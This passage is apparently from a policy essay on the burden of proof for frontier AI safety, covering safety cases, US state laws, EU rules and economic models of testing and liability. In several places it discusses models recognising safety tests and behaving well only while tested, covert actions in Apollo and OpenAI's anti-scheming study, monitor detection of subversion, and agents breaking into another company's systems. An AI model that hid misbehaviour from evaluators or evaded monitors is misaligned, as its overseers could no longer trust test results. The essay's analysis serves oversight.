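The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and a model that recognizes tests can pass all of them. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that models sometimes recognize tests and that no method guarantees an accurate report of what a powerful model believes. They also acknowledged that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety. On that evidence, a regulator that applied their thresholds literally would have had to reject any model capable of the harms in question.

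People who share Wasil's view of the stakes would accept that result. A critic can still object that a strict rule may stop a careful developer and let a less careful one, perhaps in another country, build the system first.

### What a safety case contains

The usual proposal for organizing the evidence is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already write safety cases. A safety case states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and lists the assumptions that connect them. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step, which is hard to do with test results alone.

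Four claims that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, is checking at OpenAI give an idea of the content. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, don't bring it out.
- The models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
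- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about monitoring. If monitors catch 90 percent of attempts, a model that has never tried is ten times as likely to have a record without alerts as one that has tried once. If they catch half, it is only twice as likely. A written case shows this dependence, but the reviewer still has to find out how good the monitors are. Feakins and colleagues criticize the safety cases that AI alignment researchers have sketched so far, and want the researchers to learn more from industries with long experience of writing such cases.

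### OpenAI's rule for its own training runs

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. On September 28, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which holds that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) The paper treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" rather than a requirement, because OpenAI doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

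According to Bu's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documents must cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Drug approval has no such opponent. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run stops automatically.

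Within the company, then, the training team bears the burden of proof, and the run stops if the team makes no case. The standard of proof is whatever convinces every reviewer. But the reviewers work for the company that wants the model, and OpenAI can rewrite the rule at any time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from one stage of development to the next.

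Outsiders have gained some access. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's promise of evaluators with employee-level access. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information from a report but can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. To publish something it learned only from talking to employees, Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can tell readers so, and they can draw their own conclusions.

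OpenAI wants other developers to accept similar rules. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, proposes that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Capability would be measured partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. At the first threshold, the developer would have to show that people can still monitor the model reliably. The proposal resembles affirmative safety without a numerical limit on risk, and leaves the details to standards that the industry has yet to agree on. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, where those standards might be developed.

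In September, OpenAI also urged Congress to require testing standards and independent assessments for the most advanced systems, according to *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* in The Business Times.

### State laws on frontier models

In the United States, the binding rules so far come from the states, and Illinois has the most demanding one. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

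From January 2028, such a developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines such risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

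The law does not set an acceptable level of risk. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and must then comply with its own framework. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve a model. From January 2027, a large developer will need a current filing with the state to operate a frontier model there, but the filing identifies the company, its offices, its owners and its contacts.

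Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York. Every year from 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer must examine the developer's records and report whether it has substantially complied. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result. The audit covers compliance with the statute and the company's internal controls, so a developer could pass without showing that any model is safe.

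A developer that publishes nothing, skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just over the revenue limit, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty and, as the plaintiff, would ordinarily have to prove the violation. The burden of proof is less clear for misleading statements about risk, because the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith but doesn't assign the burden of proving either. Courts may treat this as an exception that the defendant must prove, as the Kentucky judges did in Cleary's dog-bite example.

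California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also require large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the three laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audit. All three therefore create a duty to disclose, which a developer can meet by disclosing a serious risk, though the risk may have other consequences for the developer.

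### Certificates and audits

In 2025 Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, proposed that the government authorize private bodies to certify AI developers that volunteered. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm done by customers who misused their models. A developer would have to satisfy the certifier beforehand, and anyone injured by such misuse would then have a harder case against the developer, or none.

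California considered something similar. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an early version of the bill could have protected developers of certified models in civil suits. A California Assembly committee analysis describes a later version with a state commission and two levels of safety standards.

The governor signed a much weaker law on September 9, 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for recognizing expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, evidence that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the plaintiff's burden of proof does not change. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

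Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a more ambitious audit in January 2026. Auditors would have access to a company's confidential information and would check its safety and security claims as well as its practices. The proposal defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited inspection to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. The Illinois audit also emphasizes independence and access, but a company can't fail it for making weak promises as long as it keeps them.

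### European rules

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, including the results of its testing, and to give it to regulators on request. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. Because these duties overlap with California's, OpenAI addresses both in one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

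The EU's AI Act does put the burden of proof on the provider for two narrower questions. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is powerful enough to belong in the systemic-risk category, and a provider that wants an exception must supply substantiated arguments that its model doesn't present such risks. A provider that follows neither the EU's code of practice nor a recognized standard must show that it complies by other adequate means.

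The EU's product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person injured by a defective system can therefore claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless, but must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

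Under the directive, if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, which puts the adverse inference of the heater cases into law. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for her and she shows that the defect or the link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but it then has the burden of proof.

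### Which rules shift the burden

Of the laws here, only the product liability directive can make a company prove, in a dispute over harm, that its product was not defective. The AI Act shifts the burden of proof on classification and compliance, and otherwise requires documentation and risk management. SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act require disclosure, and SB 813 requires nothing of developers.

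| Rule | Who must produce evidence | To whom | Standard | If it produces nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developer, with a yearly outside audit | Public and state officials | The developer's own framework | Penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Large developer | Public and state officials | The developer's own framework | Civil penalty |
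| California SB 813 | Nobody | A court, if a developer chose an audit and someone sues | None; the audit is one piece of evidence | No consequence under the law |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Provider | European Commission | Compliance with the act, often through the code of practice | Fine, or an evaluation by the Commission |
| EU product liability directive | Injured person first, then the company | National court | Plausible claim for disclosure; likely defect or link for the complexity presumption | Presumption of a defect |
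| OpenAI's guidelines | Training team | OpenAI's senior leaders | Every reviewer's approval | The run does not continue |

The European directive requires courts to presume that a product is defective if it violates mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. If courts decide that some of the AI Act's duties are such requirements, a developer that neglects them could have to prove in court that its product was not defective.

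## What do the models predict if AI developers must prove safety?

*Affirmative safety* proposed requiring AI developers to convince a regulator that a new system is safe before they release it. The general models of the burden of proof predict several consequences of such a law, some of which would disappoint its supporters. Nobody has measured the costs and probabilities needed to apply these models, so the examples below use invented figures unless they name a source. Two recent models deal with AI regulation directly. One covers how much testing a regulator should require before release, and the other covers which companies should have safety duties.

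### Which side can prove it more cheaply

Suppose a developer can prove that a safe system is safe for $10 million, because it trained the system and kept the records. A regulator would have to spend $50 million to prove that an unsafe system is unsafe. In Hay and Spier's cost rule each side pays for proof only when it is right, so the regulator should have the burden if

chance the system is unsafe × $50 million < chance it is safe × $10 million

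The cost rule leaves the burden on the regulator whenever fewer than one system in six is unsafe, even though proof costs the regulator five times as much as the developer. When one in ten is unsafe, the regulator would spend $5 million on average with the burden, and the developer would spend $9 million.

However, the rule assumes that the regulator already knows which systems are unsafe and only has to prove it. A regulator that doesn't know must investigate every system, at $50 million each. A developer would spend only $10 million per system, even if it didn't know which were unsafe either, so in that case the developer should bear the burden of proof.

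The regulator also needs access to the system, and without it may be unable to prove anything, however much it spends. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the independent organizations that test leading models depend on the developers' voluntary cooperation, which gives them a strong reason not to offend the developers. Former employees of those companies founded many of these organizations and make up much of their staff, and Ramakrishnan supposes that many still own shares in their old employers.

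Finally, the cost rule leaves out the harm from wrong decisions. If each side can prove its case only some of the time, and the cost of proof is small compared with what is at stake, the developer should have the burden when

chance unsafe × chance the regulator can't prove it × harm from release > chance safe × chance the developer can't prove it × loss from withholding

Suppose one system in ten is unsafe and each side can prove its case half the time. Putting the burden on the regulator would then lead to the mistaken release of 5 percent of systems, and putting it on the developer would lead to the mistaken delay of 45 percent. The developer should therefore have the burden if a mistaken release is more than nine times as bad as a mistaken delay. If developers could prove safety for only one safe system in ten, the figure would rise to about 16. People who share Wasil's view of the stakes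 would put the burden on the developer in both cases, while somebody who thinks a mistaken release is only five times as bad would leave it on the regulator in both. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much worse people think a mistaken release is than a mistaken delay.

### Passing the test without doing the work

Suppose proper safety work on a system costs $50 million. A developer that has done the work can pass the regulator's test for $2 million, and one that hasn't can pass it for $7 million, perhaps by training the system on questions like those in the test.

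In Sanchirico's model, evidence induces care only if the extra cost of faking it, compared with presenting it honestly, is at least the cost of the care. Here faking costs $5 million extra and the care costs $50 million. A $1 billion penalty for failing the test would make the developer pass, but the developer would fake the result for $7 million rather than do the safety work and pass honestly for $52 million. No penalty tied to this test can make the developer do the safety work.

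The regulator could demand more tests. With eleven, an honest developer would spend $72 million in total and a dishonest one $77 million, so doing the work would be cheaper than faking it. But this assumes that the developer has to fake each test separately. If one round of training taught the system to behave well whenever it was being tested, a dishonest developer could pass all eleven for little more than the cost of faking one.

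A developer can also produce false evidence without meaning to. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's models not to take covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information relevant to a task. Across 26 tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they knew they were being tested. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

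Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence of safety if unsafe systems can recognize the test and behave well during it. Suppose one system in ten is unsafe, and a test catches nine out of ten unsafe systems and passes every safe one. A pass then lowers the probability that a system is unsafe from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If unsafe systems recognize the test half the time and behave well when they do, 55 percent of them pass, and a pass lowers the probability only to about 6 percent.

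Sanchirico's model needs adjusting when a developer's system can recognize tests. Firms in the model pay to fake evidence, but this developer gets false evidence for free and has to pay extra for a test the system can't recognize. Honest evidence may therefore cost more than misleading evidence, the reverse of what his scheme requires.

In such cases, he suggests relying instead on audits or on witnesses with nothing at stake. A regulator could inspect records that employees made while training the system, which would be harder for a developer to invent afterward than a test score. It could also question former employees who don't own shares.

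### What a clean test report can prove

In Bull and Watson's terms, a clean test report may be a document that exists in both states of the world, since unsafe systems can produce one too. But if a tester gets a system to give working instructions for a weapon, the transcript of that failure is positive evidence that the system can do so.

The theorem implies that where clean reports are easy to get, the regulator has to rely on evidence of failures. It can't expect the developer to report failures, because a developer would rather withhold a bad result that no one else has. So the theorem supports giving outsiders access to the system and a reason to look for failures.

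Developers can also use outsiders' failure to find problems as evidence of safety. If one system in ten is unsafe and testers catch half of the unsafe ones, a clean result from one team leaves a 5 percent chance of danger, as in the earlier example. Clean results from five such teams leave about 0.3 percent, if their methods differ enough to give each team an independent chance of catching an unsafe system. If all five teams would miss the same unsafe systems, the last four tests add nothing. A developer with the burden of proof would therefore want to show how hard capable people had tried to break its system and how different their methods were, much as one of Wasil's readers suggested.

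This works only if the outsiders are independent. Testers who need the developer's permission to continue their work might stay quiet even without the kind of secret deal Bull and Watson studied. This is an argument for giving testers a legal right of access.

A developer can also affect which records will exist. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, so that anyone can run a copy. If the company kept the model on its own servers, its logs could show that a criminal had used it in a cyberattack. If it published the weights, the victims would often be unable to prove which model the criminal had used. Because victims must prove that the company's model caused the harm, the company has a reason to publish the weights, which is the riskier form of release.

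### Reasons not to look

Staying ignorant doesn't help a developer that must prove safety before release, but it can help in lawsuits afterward. Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage developers from investigating the risks of their systems. Test records may help an injured person prove that the system caused the harm. They may also show that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators can order them to run tests.

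Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *Catastrophic Liability*. Drawing on research in the nuclear industry, they conclude that good documentation lowers responsible companies' liability and makes it easier for them to get insurance. But according to research they cite, Japan's system for governing nuclear power encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge before the Fukushima disaster of 2011.

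Either argument can be right, depending on what happens after a bad test result. Suppose each injured person claims $1 million. A developer without test records loses 20 percent of these cases, one whose tests found no faults loses 5 percent, and one that knew of a fault and released the system anyway loses 90 percent. One test in ten finds a fault that the developer can't fix at a reasonable cost.

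| Rule | Average cost per claim without tests | Average cost per claim with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Injured person must prove carelessness, ordinary damages | $200,000 | $135,000 |
| Same, but triple damages if the developer knew of the fault | $200,000 | $315,000 |
| Developer must prove its care, triple damages if it knew | $1,000,000 | $315,000 |

In the first row, documentation helps the developer, as Kierans and colleagues expect. In the second, testing leaves the developer worse off because it risks larger damages, as Ramakrishnan fears. In the third, the developer tests because it always loses if it has no record.

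The result in the second row depends on the faults that the developer would not repair. A developer that fixed everything it found would pay only about $50,000 per claim for testing, plus the repairs. Perverse incentives are therefore likely to be strongest for dangers that nobody yet knows how to remove, and Ramakrishnan notes that society relies on developers to discover those dangers.

He doubts that strict liability would help much. An injured person would no longer have to prove carelessness but would still have to prove that the system caused the harm, so evidence of causation would become even more dangerous for the developer to have. He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that harms someone if it had not hired independent evaluators or had failed to discover and disclose the harm. Ignorance would then cost the developer money, much as a missing record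 does in the third row.

### When the accident is the evidence

Ramakrishnan also proposes changing the burden of proof for AI accidents. If a system clearly malfunctions, for example by stealing money or by agreeing with a psychotic user's delusions, a jury could find for the injured person without further evidence that the developer was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken care. He defines a malfunction as behavior that either would be seriously unlawful if a person did it or violates a clear expectation of safety.

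The proposal resembles *res ipsa loquitur*, and its strength depends on the same likelihood ratio. Suppose one developer in ten is careless. If careful developers' systems malfunction a tenth as often as careless developers' systems, a malfunction raises the probability of carelessness to 53 percent, and reversing the burden is reasonable. If the best available safeguards only halve the malfunction rate, the probability rises to 18 percent, and a malfunction is better evidence of the technology's limits than of the company's carelessness. Gómez made the same objection to presuming that people who run dangerous activities are careless.

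Under the proposal, injured people would have less reason to find and publish evidence about how developers manage risk. Ramakrishnan accepts this drawback but thinks it wrong to make a person with a good claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits others. He also expects plaintiffs to keep looking, because evidence of serious wrongdoing increases damages. In one lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, the complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed.

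### Harms too large to pay for

The calculations for lawsuits assume that the developer can pay whatever a court awards. Ramakrishnan considers a developer with $5 billion in assets whose system might cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety programs. The table uses his figures for each program's cost and remaining risk, and the last three columns are calculated from those figures.

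| Safety program | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Assets the developer expects to lose if always liable | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

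The comprehensive program would be best for society, since it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents $800 million of expected harm. A developer that is liable for every accident chooses the basic program, because it can't lose more than it owns.

Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule, under which a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing, and he thinks it gives the developer a reason to adopt the two better programs. His figures support this for the advanced program. If the court treats that program as reasonable care, the developer pays $50 million and avoids liability, which is cheaper than the basic program at $60 million. But the advanced program is cheaper only if the court clears such a developer at least 60 percent of the time. The comprehensive program costs $200 million, twice what the developer would expect to lose with no program, so no rule about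 damages can make it worthwhile for a company that cares only about its assets.

If a developer must prove safety before release and the regulator insists on the comprehensive program, a developer that values release at $1 billion will pay for the program. Otherwise it would lose the profits from release, and that loss doesn't depend on how much it could pay after a disaster.

### How much testing approval would produce

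In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a stricter approval threshold makes a developer give up on testing sooner. Suppose an AI system starts with a 90 percent chance of being safe. Release is worth $500 million to the developer, and moving the log-odds by 1 in the right direction costs $100 million in testing.

If the regulator approves systems at a 99 percent probability of safety, the developer stops testing when the probability falls to about 44 percent, and 84 out of every 100 such systems win approval. If the regulator requires 99.9 percent, the developer stops at about 77 percent, and only 57 win approval. Per 100 systems, the stricter threshold keeps out less than one unsafe system and about 26 safe ones. Leaving aside the cost of testing, the stricter threshold is worthwhile only if releasing an unsafe system is more than about 33 times as bad as keeping out a safe one. Less valuable systems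 may not be tested. If release were worth $300 million, the developer would start testing under the 99 percent rule but not under the 99.9 percent rule.

These figures assume that the developer can always buy more evidence. To raise the probability that a system is safe from 90 to 99.9 percent, the evidence must be 111 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. A pass on the good test described earlier is ten times as likely from a safe system, so two passes would almost be enough. A pass on the test that unsafe systems recognize half the time is only 1.8 times as likely. Eight passes would be needed if they were independent, but a system that recognizes one test will probably recognize the others.

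A threshold for release also leaves the developer free to use an unproven system inside the company. Kierans and colleagues note that risks arise during development and that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods. A strict release rule makes internal use relatively more attractive. A regulator worried about systems escaping or helping to build their successors would therefore have to apply the burden of proof earlier, as OpenAI does with its own training runs.

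### Testing on the public

In Henry and Ottaviani's model, companies stop testing too early. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find in a preprint, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, that AI developers may test too much. This is because testing in their model means releasing a system to a limited number of users, who can expose everyone else to harm.

In one model, a developer and a regulator are both unsure how much harm a system will do to people other than its users, for example through fraud or political polarization. The developer is more optimistic. The two disagree without either hiding anything, but the regulator can't observe what the developer believes. The developer can release the system to everyone, or to a limited group first. Releasing it to more people is more likely to reveal how harmful it is, and everybody sees the result. In a second period, the system can go on general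 sale or be withdrawn.

Suppose one million people could each gain $10 from a system, and the developer charges them the full $10. A harmful system also does $40 of damage to others for each user, and a harmless one does none. The two periods count equally. A test on a quarter of the population has a 50 percent chance of revealing whether the system is harmful, and a test on a sixteenth has a 25 percent chance. The law makes the developer pay for all the damage.

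| Who decides | Believed chance that the system is harmful | Users in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 50% | 62,500 |
| Cautious developer | 40% | 250,000 |
| Optimistic developer | 20% | 1,000,000 |

The regulator expects each test user to cause $20 of damage for a gain of $10, and accepts that loss on a small group for what it may learn. The cautious developer expects $16 of damage per user, so it tests on four times as many people as the regulator would. The optimistic developer expects only $8 and sees no reason to limit the release. Making developers pay for damage doesn't correct this, because they act on the damage they expect, which is less than the regulator expects.

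The regulator could tax the system in advance according to its own estimate of the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the right tax would depend on the developer's beliefs, and a developer that had to report them would exaggerate its worry to lower its tax. The regulator does better by setting the number of test users itself and deciding on general release when the results are in, which requires knowing only its own beliefs. In the example, it would allow 62,500 test users, and either developer would use the whole allowance.

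Guerreiro and colleagues compare this policy with the "sandboxes" in which financial regulators let companies test products on a few customers. They also cite a voluntary case from April 2026, when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group to learn about its risks before a wider release.

In this model, the burden of proof depends on whether the regulator expects the system's benefits to exceed its harm. If it does, the developer may release the system to everyone without testing. Otherwise, the developer may not release it to everyone until a test shows that it is good enough. Unlike the maxim on special access, this argument doesn't depend on the developer knowing more than the regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues think liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is small, and courts can measure the damage and make developers pay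 for it.

The policy is the best one by the regulator's estimate of the risk, but it is costly if that estimate is too high. Suppose the optimistic developer is right that the chance of harm is 20 percent. Releasing the system to everyone would bring a net gain of $2 million in the first period. Everyone would then know whether it was harmful, so the second period would bring $8 million on average. Under the regulator's limit, the first period brings $125,000. Three times out of four the test reveals nothing and the regulator withdraws the system, so the second period brings only $2 million on average.

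The model also assumes that test results are public and informative, but a short test is unlikely to reveal a rare catastrophe. If release can't be reversed, the model gives no reason to test on the public, so the regulator should approve systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest.

Competition may make it harder for the regulator to learn what the developers know. An earlier version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes a 2024 model by Steven Callander and Hongyi Li in which companies understand a technology's effects better than the regulator does. In that model, more competition among the companies weakens the regulator's ability to get reliable information, and the regulator becomes less likely to approve beneficial technologies.

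### Duties on only one company in the chain

Most AI products pass through at least two companies. One develops a general-purpose model, and another adapts it for a particular use, such as summarizing doctors' notes. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find that a weak safety duty on the second company alone can make the product less safe than no duty at all. Putting the burden of proof on that company can seem sensible because it knows how people will use the product.

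In the simplest version of the model, the developer first brings the system to some level of safety, and the downstream company then raises it further. Each company's cost grows with the square of its own contribution. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level, or floor, for either company's stage.

Suppose revenue is 4 for each unit of final safety, the companies split it equally, and a contribution of x costs x². Without regulation, each company contributes 1, because it gains 2 from each unit it adds and any safety beyond the first unit costs more than 2 per unit. The formulas give these results for different floors.

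| Floor | Developer contributes | Final safety | Developer's gain | Downstream company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 on the downstream company | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 2.2 on the downstream company | 0.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 1.5 on the developer | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 4 |
| 1.5 on the developer and 3 on the downstream company | 1.5 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

In the second row, the developer knows that the downstream company must reach 1.8 whatever it receives, so the developer does no safety work and keeps half the revenue. The downstream company does nearly twice as much safety work as before and earns almost nothing. The final product is less safe than before because the developer has cut more safety work than the downstream company has added. Any floor between 1.5 and 2 has this effect in the example. A lower floor changes nothing, and a higher one raises safety,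 but the developer leaves almost all the work to the downstream company.

Minimum safety requirements for both companies make the product safer and leave both better off than without regulation. On its own, each company stops its safety work too early, because it pays the full cost of that work and receives only half the revenue. When both face a minimum, each company knows that the other will also do more.

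The example fixes the companies' shares in advance. Laufer and colleagues also let the companies bargain over their shares after the regulator announces the floors, and a floor can still backfire. In one of their numerical examples, three companies adapt the same model, and a floor that applies only to those three makes two of the three products less safe.

In his Fast Company Middle East article *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares such a rule to one that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but imposes no duties on their suppliers. He also says the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

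Two of its assumptions matter for the burden of proof. The first is that customers pay more for safety, which is doubtful when the harm falls on other people. The second is that the regulator sees exactly how safe a product is, so nobody has to prove anything. A downstream company that had to prove its product was safe would need evidence about the underlying model that only the developer has, and the developer would have little reason to supply it without a duty of its own. The developer can't test for every use its customers will find. Each company could more easily bear the burden for its own stage, since it has the records of that work.
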